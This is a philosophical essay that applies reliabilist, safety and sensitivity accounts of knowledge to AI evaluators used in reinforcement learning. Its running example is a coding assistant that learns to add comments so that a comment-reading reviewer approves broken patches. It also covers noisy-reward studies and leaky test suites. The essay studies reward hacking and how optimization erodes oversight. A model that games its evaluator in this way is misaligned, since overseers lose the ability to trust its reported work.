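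Without correction, the noisy rewards made models worse instead of only slowing their learning. In one test, the checker approved 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in the standard format and 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. J was therefore 0.75 for standard-format answers and 0.35 for the others. Although both figures are positive, training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the two corrections, it rose to 31.2% and 31.9% respectively. Noise also damaged abilities outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after noisy training, whereas training on clean rewards left it unchanged.

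These results are hard to reconcile with "rate, not fate". One difference is that Cai and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, as developers often do. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, training settles at a balance that depends on J, so a noisier evaluator leaves a worse model however long training lasts. But their theory still places that balance above the starting point whenever J is positive, so it can't explain a model that ends up worse than it began. Systematic errors are a more likely explanation in the format test. The errors there depended on how an answer was written as well as on whether it was right, and the theory assumes that this doesn't happen.

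Gupta and Joshi report that training on random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the model should have had nothing to learn from them. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, but one proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. Lv and colleagues obtained their best-known figure with a related model on the same benchmark, so that figure may overstate how much noise training can tolerate.

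Measured accuracy is still a useful, though rough, guide to which evaluator to train against. On 500 mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues counted 52 errors by a rule-based checker and 249 by a language-model judge. In their training runs, all four models had lower average scores when trained against a language-model judge than against the rule-based checker, and one scored below its untrained level. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that was far more accurate than its rival but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, and a checklist-based judge that trained better policies than more accurate reward models did.

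### Accurate on which cases?

A method's accuracy, and therefore its reliability, depends on the cases it is applied to. The comment-reading reviewer never changed her method, but the share of her approvals that were right fell from 93% to 30% because training changed the patches she saw.

Accuracy can shift this way even when nobody trains against the evaluator. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that judged answers without an answer key. As the models producing the answers became stronger, its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83%. The stronger models presumably made more convincing mistakes. An overseer who had measured the checker on a weak model's answers would have had a figure that was accurate for those answers but not for a stronger model's.

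This is a practical version of what philosophers call the generality problem. Only a type of process has a success rate, because a single act of forming a belief yields one belief, which is either true or false. But every act belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. She formed this belief by sight, but also by sight in good light, and by recognizing the shape of a leaf. These types differ in reliability, and a reliabilist must say which of them determines whether her belief is justified.

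If the process type is too broad, a careful look and a hurried glance count as equally reliable because both are cases of seeing. If it is so narrow that it covers only this one belief, the process is perfectly reliable whenever the belief is true, and every lucky guess is justified. Goldman had already noticed the problem in 1979. He thought people ordinarily classify processes broadly, but he could not state the rule they follow.

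He also saw that a process's reliability depends on the circumstances. He imagined a benevolent demon who arranges the world so that wishful thinking usually yields truths. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, but it seems odd to call the resulting beliefs justified. He considered counting only surroundings that nobody has purposely arranged to fit or conflict with the beliefs in question. A reviewer whose queue of patches comes from an assistant trained on her own approvals is close to the excluded case, even if nobody meant to mislead her. Excluding those patches might save the claim that her method is reliable, but it wouldn't help the overseer decide what to do with them.

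An overseer also has to choose between types, and a broad one can hide what she needs to know. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the test suites looked harmless on average, but nearly half of the reward they gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that inspecting 16 samples per task could predict where this would happen, and that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false approvals. Here "this suite on this task" was a more useful type than "test suites of this kind".

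A reliabilist can generalize from this and tell the overseer to use whichever type best predicts errors in the cases she is about to face. I think that is the right practical answer, but during training she doesn't yet know what those cases will be.

### Measuring again after optimization

The obvious reply is to measure again if the population changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

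This works on the comment-reading reviewer. Suppose the overseer audits 50 of the reviewer's approvals by running the patches in full. At the time of the original test, the overseer would have found three or four bad patches. Once every patch has comments, the overseer would find about 20. Because the reviewer's failure is a fall in accuracy, the overseer can detect it by measuring accuracy on the right patches, without a theory of what the verdicts are based on.

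By the time of the second audit, however, the assistant has already trained on the false approvals. Accuracy can fall quickly. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained on answers chosen by its own majority vote, and the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. More frequent audits shorten the delay, but each one takes time and money. A later audit also can't help an overseer who must choose an evaluator before training starts. At that point, the cue evaluator and the content evaluator had identical scores.

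The reply also assumes that someone can still establish whether a verdict is correct. For patches this is usually possible, though not always easy. Gupta and Joshi report that a coding benchmark's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but only about half of these approvals proved wrong on closer inspection. For a research report on a question that human experts judge badly, there may be no extended test to run. A second panel of experts with the same blind spots would approve the same mistakes, and the measured accuracy would stay high.

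Cai and colleagues do measure again during training. Their procedure sends about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small language model, and uses the answers this model accepts to keep updating the estimated rate of false rejections. The procedure treats the checker's approvals as correct, which is reasonable for a checker that made no false approvals on 500 problems. If applied to the comment-reading reviewer, it would miss every broken patch she let through, because it never examines approvals. The small model's mistakes would also affect the estimate, since the procedure doesn't check them.

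To choose well before training, an overseer would have to know how an evaluator would judge outputs that the policy has not yet produced. The robustness checks that Durán and Formanek accept can supply some of this knowledge, because they test the evaluator on deliberately altered cases. A reliabilist can use these checks, but they support trust in the evaluator by showing what it would do in other circumstances, which its record of correct verdicts does not establish.

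## The view that a verdict must not be one that could easily have been wrong

When the developers chose the comment-reading reviewer, 93% of her approvals were right, but that figure covers only the patches she happened to see. Under the safety condition, a verdict deserves trust only if it could not easily have been wrong. A philosopher who accepts this condition would want the overseer to ask also about the patches the reviewer could easily have seen instead.

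### Three statements of the condition

In 1999, Ernest Sosa defined a belief as safe if "not easily would S believe that p without it being the case that p", where S is the believer and p is what she believes (quoted in Bogardus 2012, *Knowledge Under Threat*). He also put it as a conditional: if S were to believe that p, then p would be true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he reads this conditional so strictly that a single false belief in any close world makes the actual belief unsafe.

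Timothy Williamson is just as strict. His version from 2000 is "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". The similar cases can include beliefs about other things. Suppose Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads "Oranges are fruits", and the second reads "America is a province of Australia". On at least one of Williamson's formulations, Pat does not know that oranges are fruits, because the same method could easily have given her a different belief that was false. But Williamson thinks that whether a case is similar enough to matter depends partly on whether one would grant knowledge, so he doesn't offer the condition as an independent test for knowledge.

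Pritchard's version is more promising for an overseer, who needs something she can apply, because it avoids this circle. On his view, someone's belief is safe if it is true in most of the nearby worlds where they form a belief about the same matter in the same way, and in all of the very close ones.

A belief can be safe even if the person might easily not have formed it. A woman who sees a car coming can safely believe that it is coming, even if she might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead. In the same way, an evaluator can reject many good patches and still give only safe approvals.

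The words "in the same way" are there because of cases like Robert Nozick's grandmother, which Comesaña recounts in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*. A grandmother sees her grandson and correctly believes that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him out of sight and she would still have believed that he was well. So if he could easily have been ill, she could easily have held the belief falsely. But she actually formed it by looking at him, and she could not easily have gone wrong that way. Nozick used the case to refine his own condition, and similar examples led Sosa to relativize safety to the basis of the belief. A reviewer who has run a thorough test on a patch is in the same position. Perhaps she would have taken the author's word if the test server had been down, but that doesn't make her actual approval unsafe, since it rests on the test.

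For Pritchard, the basis of a belief is what the believer actually relies on, whatever she thinks it is. So if a reviewer relied on the comments, the relevant cases are those with similar comments.

In oversight, an approval can then count as safe if nearly all the outputs that the evaluator would approve on the same basis in nearby cases are good. The "nearly all" standard is closer to Pritchard's version of the condition than to Sosa's or Williamson's, which almost any evaluator in use would fail.

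### A Covid detector that relied on the edges of the image

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies the safety condition to algorithms. He thinks people should trust an algorithm, in the sense of accepting its output without further inquiry, only if they are in a position to know that the output is correct. He argues against Durán and Formanek's view that reliability is enough for trust.

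In his main example, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid from chest X-rays. The images of patients with Covid come from one public collection and those of patients without it from another. The model does extremely well in testing, but part of its success comes from differences between the collections that are unrelated to the disease, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. The example follows work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who combined images of healthy lungs with the background of a Covid patient's X-ray and found that the detector did worse on the resulting images.

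Vandenburgh thinks the hospital should not rely on such a model even if it works reasonably well in practice, because a correct diagnosis may depend on how the patient happened to stand. He distinguishes this from the stopped clock, where reading a clock is a perfectly good method and the bad luck lies in the clock. The detector's method itself depends on luck, which he finds closer to holding a bus company liable for a crash merely because it runs most of the city's buses. The comment-reading reviewer resembles the detector, because her method depends on luck even when nothing around her goes wrong.

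Whether a diagnosis could easily have been wrong depends on which cases are nearby, and these can't be identified by measuring the distance between images. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, hardly anything about the world would be different, but the pixels might no longer match at all. A hacker might also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's. The two images would be identical, but much about the world would have to change before anyone hacked the hospital's records.

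Overall resemblance between worlds is also an unreliable guide. In an example Bogardus borrows from David Lewis, it seems true that there would have been a nuclear war if Nixon had pressed the button, even though the war would have made the world utterly unlike the actual one. Bogardus recommends starting instead with the plain conditional, by asking whether a belief would be true if the person formed it in this way, in this situation. An overseer can likewise ask whether the next patch will work if the reviewer approves it because of its comments.

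Vandenburgh's second medical example shows that whether a verdict is safe can depend on where it is given. In the example, a detector distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but misclassifies SARS as Covid. If we assume for simplicity that it flags everyone with either disease and nobody else, about 1% of its Covid diagnoses are wrong in a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, but a third are wrong in a hospital with 100 Covid patients and 50 SARS patients. Vandenburgh holds that in a hospital like the second, all the detector's Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because any patient it flags could easily have had SARS.

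Vandenburgh suggests thinking of each patient as a random draw from the local population. A possibility then counts as nearby if it is probable enough, given that the model has diagnosed Covid. A sufficiently unlikely error is therefore not nearby. Pritchard, by contrast, thinks that a lottery win is a close possibility however long the odds. Philosophers may prefer Pritchard's treatment of lotteries, but Vandenburgh's proposal suits oversight better, because an overseer can estimate how often approved patches are bad, and what a policy learns also depends on how often it is rewarded for them.

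### Adversaries, and why training resembles one

Researchers can often change a model's output by making tiny alterations to its input. Vandenburgh mentions a method that changes how a model classifies an image by altering a single pixel. He thinks such a model can still give safe outputs, because people are also easy to fool and can still know things. A determined adversary could dress up mules as zebras, and a good liar can deceive almost anyone. Yet visitors to an ordinary zoo know that they are looking at zebras, because nobody there is likely to have disguised a mule. In his view, safety depends much more on whether somebody is likely to try to trick the model where it is in use than on whether somebody could, and a hospital can deal with that risk by keeping adversaries away from its images.

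In a footnote, he allows an exception for cases where nobody can secure the inputs and the adversaries are likely to be sophisticated. The model itself may then have to withstand attack. His examples come from social media, where people who run bots want to get past bot detectors and can post what they like.

An evaluator whose verdicts train a policy is nearly in this exceptional position. The overseer can't keep the policy away from the evaluator's inputs, since those inputs are the policy's outputs. Even if no one intends an attack, training does much of what an attacker would do, because it makes whatever wins approval more common. Vandenburgh mentions a milder version of the problem, called "performative prediction". People who learn how an algorithm makes its decisions may change their behaviour, and the algorithm then faces different cases from those its designers prepared it for.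 A policy in training changes in this way at every update.

An approval can therefore lose its safety even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Suppose a reviewer would approve a particular good patch with careful comments both at the original test and at the end of training. She would have the same reason each time, and she would be right each time. But about 7% of the patches with comments were broken at the original test, and 70% were by the end of training. If the overseer counts an approval as safe only when the error rate is at most 10%, the first approval is safe and the second is not. The second resembles Henry's true belief about the one real barn among façades, except that the reviewer's own approvals helped make broken patches with comments more common.

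The earlier approval does not become unsafe in retrospect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that how close a possible world is depends on when someone forms the belief. A person who read in May 2009 that London would host the 2012 Olympics could safely believe it, even though in some possible worlds that were just like the actual one in 2009, the British economy later collapsed and the games never took place. So an overseer may be right to rely on the reviewer's verdicts about an untrained assistant, but she would be wrong to assume that the next thousand verdicts will be safe because these were.

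Vandenburgh asks only that a model withstand the changes its users expect. In training, the overseer knows the direction of the change in advance, since the assistant will produce more of whatever the evaluator approves. The safety view therefore gives her a reason, which a test score does not, to look before training for bad patches that the assistant rarely writes now but would write more often if the evaluator approved them. It is unclear how well she can predict these patches in general, but added comments would be easy to predict because they are easy to write and any programmer could think of adding them.

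### The two evaluators before training

The content evaluator, who errs at random 10% of the time, had the same test results as the reviewer who relied on comments. The safety condition should explain what was wrong with the reviewer who relied on comments, but it does not clearly do so at the time of the test.

Both evaluators fail the strict versions. The content evaluator's 4 wrong approvals out of 58 were random slips, and the possibility of a random slip is as close as the possibility of a lottery ticket winning. So when she approves a good patch, she could easily have been looking at a bad one and approved it by mistake. After training, only about one in 82 of her approvals is wrong, but Sosa's original condition would still count against her if the possibility of that wrong approval is close enough.

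The lenient version gives both evaluators the same result, because about 7% of each one's approvals are wrong. An overseer who tolerates 10% will call both safe, and one who tolerates 5% will call neither safe. The results differ only once training has changed the patches, and by then the developers have already rewarded the broken ones.

Vandenburgh looks for nearby errors in another way, which does separate the two evaluators. Some image classifiers use the presence of water to tell gulls from warblers. To test for this, one can replace the gull with a warbler, keep the watery background, and see whether the classifier still answers "gull". Similarly, the overseer could take a good patch with comments, break one line of its code, and resubmit it. The reviewer who goes by comments would approve it every time, and the content evaluator about one time in ten.

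But it is unclear whether this is still a test of safety. Whether the broken version counts as nearby should depend on how easily the assistant could have written it, and in the original test the assistant seldom put comments on broken patches. Vandenburgh says that the relevant inputs may be ones nobody will ever see in practice. That fits badly with his treatment of adversaries, where an altered image is far away as long as no one is likely to alter it. He could answer that warblers do sometimes turn up near water, and that some broken patches do have comments. But then the question is again how many, and for both evaluators the answer is 4 in 58. The swap is informative because it tests the sensitivity condition, which concerns what the evaluator would do if the patch were bad, however improbable that is.

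### Beliefs that are safe too easily

Paige multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, is broken and produces random answers. This time it happens to display 156, and she believes it. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, uses this case to illustrate a well-known difficulty. The product of 12 and 13 is 156 in every possible world, so there is no world in which Paige falsely believes that it is. Her belief therefore meets the original condition, even though she was obviously lucky.

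This problem affects nearly all evaluators, not only those that judge mathematics. Whether a piece of code meets a fixed specification is the same in every possible world, as is whether a proof is valid. If the overseer asked only whether this very patch could have been bad, every correct approval would count as safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same problem in the barn example, since the real barn in front of Henry could not have been a façade.

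The usual remedy is to globalize the condition, extending it to other beliefs the person could easily have formed. Pritchard now counts every belief that she could easily have formed on the same basis. Paige might have believed that 12 times 13 is 146, so her belief is unsafe. Hirvelä objects that much then depends on how one describes the basis. Sofia points at an apple in a bowl and correctly believes that it is an apple, unaware that all the other fruits in the bowl are plastic. If her basis is that she sees something that looks like an apple, she could not easily have gone wrong, because all the apples are real. Hirvelä proposes that Sofia knows only if she could not easily have answered her question wrongly using the same generally reliable ability. If her question is what the bowl contains, she might easily have taken a plastic orange for a real one, so she does not know. She can still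 know that there is a bowl on the table, since that answers a different question. He admits that he can offer only rough guidance on how to identify someone's question, and that it depends partly on her practical interests.

In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao uses two cases to explain why he doubts that any such restriction will work. In the first, Roger's friend Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6, tells him that MI6 keeps no collection of living brains in vats. Novak thinks he is lying to protect a secret, but MI6 has no such collection, so what he tells Roger is true. Roger is right by luck, but because Novak is reliable on every other subject, the only falsehood Roger could easily pick up is that Novak believes what he says. In the second case, a teacher named Stella privately rejects evolution but teaches it from good sources, and her school requires her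 to say that she believes what she teaches. Her pupils surely learn that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but they too could easily come to believe, falsely, that their teacher believes it. Roger and the pupils are all unsafe if beliefs about what the speaker believes count, and all safe if they don't, so neither choice gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

The point about necessary truths matters for evaluators, so a safety condition for verdicts has to cover other outputs, as the version above does by referring to nearby cases. Zhao's dilemma mostly doesn't matter for them, because an evaluator nearly always answers the same question, whether the output is good, and the alternatives are the other outputs the policy could easily have submitted. The overseer still has to decide whether to count only attempts at the same task or at similar tasks too, but unlike the philosophers,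 she doesn't need a rule that also explains what Stella's pupils know.

Another of Hirvelä's cases, adapted from John Greco, raises a more serious worry. Fred, who is colourblind, looks at a frog and correctly believes that it is green. Every frog in the region is green, and frogs of other colours could not easily have got there. His belief is therefore safe on the original condition, but only because of which frogs are around him. Counting his beliefs about red things as well would show that he is unreliable about colour. An overseer may have no such cases to count. Suppose an assistant almost never writes a bad patch, and a reviewer approves everything it submits. Nearly all her approvals are right, and nearby bad patches are rare, so her approvals are safe even on the broadened condition. Their safety depends on the assistant, and if the assistant gets worse, nothing about the reviewer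 will stop them from becoming unsafe.

### Knowledge that could easily have been error

Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe. Bogardus retells a case by Juan Comesaña in which Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a Halloween party at Andy's house. Andy wants to avoid a man named Michael, so Judy has instructions to give Michael the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party elsewhere. One guest seriously considers coming disguised as Michael but decides against it. He gets Judy's directions and believes them. According to Comesaña, he knows where the party is, though he could easily have formed the same belief on the same basis and been wrong.

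Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh give a similar example. Someone drinks a glass of pure water and believes that it is pure. The person next to him has just won the lottery, and would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the glass if she had lost. Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows that the water is pure, since nothing actually went wrong.

Bogardus replies that in both cases the danger had passed before the belief was formed. If you put on a gas mask just in time as poisonous gas fills your house, you were in danger a moment ago but can now breathe safely. Likewise, once the guest has decided against the disguise, Judy's directions will lead him to the party, and once the neighbour has won the lottery, the water is no longer under threat.

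Williamson answers the water case differently, holding that pure and poisoned water give the drinker different bases for his belief even if he can't taste the difference, so the poisoned glass doesn't count against the belief's safety. Hirvelä points out that by this standard a real barn and a façade should also provide different bases, which would make Henry's belief safe. The consequence would be worse for an evaluator, because if a working patch and a broken patch with the same comments gave a reviewer different bases, none of her correct approvals could be unsafe. An overseer therefore has to describe the basis by what the evaluator responds to, which here is the comments.

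After defending safety, Bogardus offers a counterexample of his own. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office at a cereal factory. Someone has left a radioactive isotope nearby, and when it decays, which could happen at any moment, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Improbably, it has not decayed yet. Smith walks in at 8:22, looks at the clock and believes it is 8:22. Bogardus thinks she knows the time, because the clock is working perfectly. But this time the danger has not passed, so her belief is unsafe.

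Pritchard responds by considering only the close worlds in which Smith reads a working clock, and in all of them she is right. Hirvelä thinks that this makes too many beliefs safe. Tom takes his temperature with a thermometer picked at random from a box and gets the right result, unaware that all the others in the box are faulty. If the basis for his belief is the working thermometer, the belief is safe, but it seems clear that he doesn't know his temperature.

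Sosa himself eventually gave up the safety condition. In his example, someone sees a red surface in white light, but a jokester controls both the surface and the lighting and could even more easily have shown her a white surface in red light. Sosa thinks it plausible that she knows the surface is red. Comesaña compares this with Harry Frankfurt's cases about responsibility. In one such case, Abe decides to raise his arm and raises it. A neuroscientist would have made him decide to raise it if he had wavered, but never had to intervene. Most philosophers who discuss the case hold Abe responsible, although he could not have done otherwise. Comesaña suggests that Sosa came to see knowledge in a similar way, as depending on how a belief actually came about rather than on what the jokester might have done. Sosa still gives safety a smaller role, requiring that the believer's competence would not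 easily produce a false belief in conditions that are normal for using it.

For an overseer, what matters in these disputes is when the danger arises. If the assistant has finished its work and nobody will train it on the verdicts, she is like the party guest and need not worry about dangers that never materialized. During training she is more like Smith, who may know that it is 8:22 but would be foolish to run the factory by that clock for the rest of the morning. Sosa's weaker requirement doesn't help her much either. An evaluator may be highly competent in normal conditions, but training against it can end those conditions.

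Some philosophers also argue more generally that knowledge tolerates what they call modal luck, the luck of being in a world where one's efforts succeed. They begin with achievements other than knowledge. Suppose a man promised to drive his neighbour to hospital, but her sister took her instead, and she told him so. On his way home he stops to help a stranded motorist, out of simple concern for the motorist. He would have stopped even if his neighbour had been waiting, which would have been wrong. He still seems to deserve credit for stopping. If a person can deserve credit for a good action that could easily have been a bad one, and if knowledge is likewise a success that we credit to someone's abilities, it is hard to see why knowledge alone should have to be safe. These philosophers add that the usual case for safety is circular, because it appeals to Henry's ignorance to show that knowledge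 must be safe, and to the safety condition to explain why Henry is ignorant.

A defender of the safety condition could draw on Craig's account of good informants and answer that other people rely on knowledge in a way they don't rely on a good deed. Whether or not this succeeds as an account of knowledge, it is enough to justify requiring safety in oversight, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about fake-barn cases. A reviewer may deserve full credit for approving one sound patch, but an overseer who trains on her verdicts also relies on all her other verdicts.

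## The view that a verdict must change when the output is bad

On the sensitivity view, an approval deserves trust only if the evaluator would have withheld it had the output been bad. A reviewer who approves everything an excellent assistant submits does not meet this condition. Her approvals are safe, because the assistant hardly ever writes a bad patch, but she would have approved a bad patch just as readily.

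### Nozick's tracking conditions

Robert Nozick built this idea into his account of knowledge in 1981. As Baumann (2008) sets it out in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, a person knows something if four conditions hold:

1. It is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If it were not true, she would not believe it.
4. If it were true, she would believe it.

The third condition is sensitivity, and the fourth is often called adherence. Adherence requires that the person would still believe the claim in close possibilities where it is true but something else is different, so it adds to the first two conditions, which require only a true belief. A reviewer who approves a working patch fails this condition if she would have rejected it had the assistant chosen different variable names. Nozick also required that the person use the same method in the imagined case as in the actual one, to handle the case of the grandmother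 who sees that her grandson is well.

Sensitivity is not equivalent to safety, though it looks like safety's contrapositive. A person's belief is safe if it would be true were she to hold it, and sensitive if she would not hold it were it false. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A", but Baumann notes that this rule fails for conditionals about what would have happened. In a dry town, for example, it may be true that if it had rained yesterday, it would not have rained hard. It doesn't follow that if it had rained hard, it would not have rained.

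An approval's safety depends on all the nearby cases in which the evaluator would approve, while its sensitivity depends only on the nearest cases in which the output is bad, even if they are far away. The reviewer with the excellent assistant gives approvals that are safe but insensitive.

An approval can also be sensitive but unsafe. Suppose an assistant writes three drafts of a sorting function and submits the correct one. The draft it was next most likely to submit crashes on every list, and the reviewer's test would have caught that. It was only slightly less likely to submit the third draft, which fails on lists that contain duplicates, and her test would have missed that. Her approval is sensitive because she would have rejected the nearest bad draft, but unsafe because she could easily have approved the third.

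### Sensitivity as an error rate

In practice, it is often unclear which bad draft is nearest. Baumann doubts that anyone can rank possible worlds by closeness without being arbitrary, which is a problem for both conditions. Sherrilyn Roush avoids the ranking by using probabilities, an approach she introduced in her 2005 book *Tracking Truth*. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, gives two conditions, where the vertical bar means "given that":

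- Sensitivity: P(she does not believe p | p is false) is above a threshold s.
- Adherence: P(she believes p | p is true) is above a threshold t.

The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of error is for whoever is deciding whether she knows p. Every way in which p could be false counts in proportion to its probability. Roush imagines a cosmic ray that vaporizes a tree, settles in its place and looks exactly like it. That world may be physically more similar to the actual one than a world in which landscapers have hauled the tree away. But the cosmic ray is so improbable that it hardly affects whether someone looking at the tree knows it is there.

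For an evaluator, p is the claim that an output is good, and believing p means approving the output. Adherence is then the true-positive rate. Roush (2017) points out in *Closure Failure and Scientific Inquiry* that the level of sensitivity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. An evaluator therefore tracks quality if it approves most good outputs and few bad ones.

Requiring a verdict to change when the output is bad is stronger than requiring accuracy. Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, illustrates the difference with a case adapted from Jonathan Adler, in which one in a thousand widgets from a factory is defective. Smith approves every widget without looking. In one version of the case, Jones uses a detector that errs on one widget in a thousand, whether the widget is sound or defective. Both are right 99.9% of the time, but Smith approves every defective widget,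 while Jones approves only 0.1% of them. If 5,000 of the next 10,000 widgets are defective, Jones will make about ten mistakes and Smith will make 5,000.

Roush measures the quality of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which for an approval is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Jones's ratio is 999. Smith's is 1, so his approval adds no information about the factory. In the original test, both evaluators of the coding assistant had a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Because 60 of the assistant's 100 patches were correct, the odds that a patch was correct were 1.5 to 1 before the verdict. An approval multiplied those odds by 9, to 13.5 to 1, which is why 93.1% of approvals were right.

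### How training changes the nearest bad patch

On that test, the reviewer who judges patches by their comments meets Roush's two conditions as well as the content evaluator does. She rejects 90% of the wrong patches because that 90% have no comments. If the assistant had failed to fix a bug that it actually fixed, it would most likely have submitted a patch without comments, and she would have rejected it.

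After training, every patch has comments. If the assistant had failed then, it would have submitted a wrong patch with comments, and she would have approved it. Her sensitivity has fallen from 90% to zero, and her likelihood ratio has dropped from 9 to 1, though she judges exactly as she did before. Her sensitivity therefore depends partly on what the assistant's failures look like.

If a given piece of code is correct, its correctness is a necessary truth. Roush acknowledges that sensitivity is undefined for necessary truths and gives separate conditions for knowing them. An overseer can avoid the problem by asking what the reviewer would have done if the assistant had submitted a wrong patch for the same bug, but the answer depends on which wrong patch the assistant would have submitted.

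The factory example understates the danger. Jones can cope with many more defective widgets because her false-positive rate stays the same. However, Roush mentions that the detector's error rates hold only for this manufacturer's widgets, since the detector is tuned to the defects its process creates. A policy under training is like a factory that changes its process after each inspection. It may produce new kinds of defects as well as more of the old ones, and then even Jones's false-positive rate can rise.

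Roush's full definition partly addresses this. Her two conditional probabilities are shorthand for a requirement that must hold across a range of possible situations. If that range includes an assistant that comments every patch, the comment-reading reviewer fails the requirement before training begins. The overseer still has to decide which situations belong in the range. Resubmitting a good patch with one line broken, for instance, would add wrong patches with comments to the range, even if the assistant seldom writes them today.

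### Buses, gatecrashers and incentives

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, offer a reason to care about sensitivity even if nobody cares about knowledge. They begin with a legal puzzle about a bus that causes harm. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The probability that the bus belongs to the company is the same in both versions, yet courts accept the witness's testimony and typically won't hold the company liable on its market share alone.

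In another version of the puzzle, a thousand people attend a stadium event and only ten of them bought tickets. John attended, so the chance that he is a gatecrasher is 99%, but it seems wrong to convict him on that figure.

Enoch and colleagues explain these reactions in terms of sensitivity. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus, but the market share would have been the same. If John had bought a ticket, a court relying on the crowd figures would still have convicted him.

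Enoch and colleagues deny that this alone gives courts a reason to reject statistics. Suppose you had to choose the legal system your children will live under. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other is less respectable by philosophers' standards but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

Their own justification for the courts' suspicion concerns conduct and extends Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of a defendant's character. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to pay. If nearly everyone inside is a gatecrasher and the court relies on that, it will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket. If nearly everyone has paid, such evidence will help clear him whatever he does. Either way, the law gives him almost no reason to buy a ticket.

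Suppose a ticket costs $30 and the fine is $200. If witnesses lead the court to fine 70% of gatecrashers and, by mistake, 30% of ticket holders, gatecrashing raises John's expected fine from $60 to $140, so buying a ticket is worth it. If the court fines everyone in the crowd, his expected fine is $200 with or without a ticket, so buying one would waste $30.

Before the event, John can reason that if he doesn't gatecrash, the court won't punish him. At his trial, the corresponding claim is that the court would not have punished him if he had not gatecrashed. If that claim is true, the verdict is sensitive. Enoch and colleagues conclude that knowledge and good incentives both depend on conditionals of this kind, but add that real incentives are more complicated. For instance, if courts accept evidence of past gatecrashing, people have more reason not to start. Where relying on statistics does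 not weaken incentives enough to matter, their argument gives no reason to reject statistical evidence.

Others disagree about how much sensitivity should matter in law. Michael Pardo argues that safety is the legally relevant property. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend the earlier account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Roush objects to the choice between the two legal systems because she defines knowledge as requiring a low false-positive rate, which is itself a kind of accuracy.

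She also responds to Enoch and Fisher's point in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that any working system will convict some innocent people. She replies that a court that relies on crowd figures is certain to convict every innocent person prosecuted on that evidence. In her version of the case, 100 people attend a concert, 40 of them with tickets, and the organizers catch and sue 45. Each of the 45 is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, which is enough in a civil trial. But as many as 40 of the 45 judgments could be wrong, depending on whom the organizers happened to catch.

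### From defendants to policies

The arithmetic of the incentive argument also applies to training. The court that relied on witnesses fined gatecrashers 40 percentage points more often than ticket holders, which gave John his reason to pay. The corresponding difference for a policy is Youden's index, which determines how much more reward a good output gets on average than a bad one. An evaluator that approves every patch because the assistant has a good record reduces this difference to zero, as does a court that fines the whole crowd. Smith and Jones are equally accurate on the factory's normal output, but only Jones would reward a policy for quality.

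As in law, this reason applies only where the verdicts affect conduct. If an overseer is grading a finished batch, will not use the verdicts for training or selection, and both kinds of error are equally bad for her, she can choose the more accurate evaluator even if it is insensitive.

The analogy breaks down because John responds to what he expects the court to do. If the court secretly convicted people on crowd figures, he might still buy a ticket, believing it would protect him. Training makes approved outputs more frequent whether or not the policy expects anything or even represents the evaluator. Secrecy therefore protects an insensitive evaluator much less than it would protect the court.

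John can also use foresight to consider climbing the fence for the first time, whereas training can reinforce only the kinds of bad patch the policy already produces.

The cases also differ in that John is one person among a thousand and can barely change the share of people who paid, whereas the assistant writes all the patches, so a change in its behaviour changes the whole record. An overseer who relies on that record may be changing it with her own verdicts.

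Finally, John has only two options in the story, to pay or to gatecrash, but in reality he might forge a ticket. A guard who checks tickets but cannot recognize forgeries is sensitive as long as nobody forges them, but checking tickets this way also gives people a reason to forge them.

### Knowledge of what has not happened yet

Most philosophers who write about sensitivity are critical of it. Only four of the thirteen essays in *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* defend the principle, according to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

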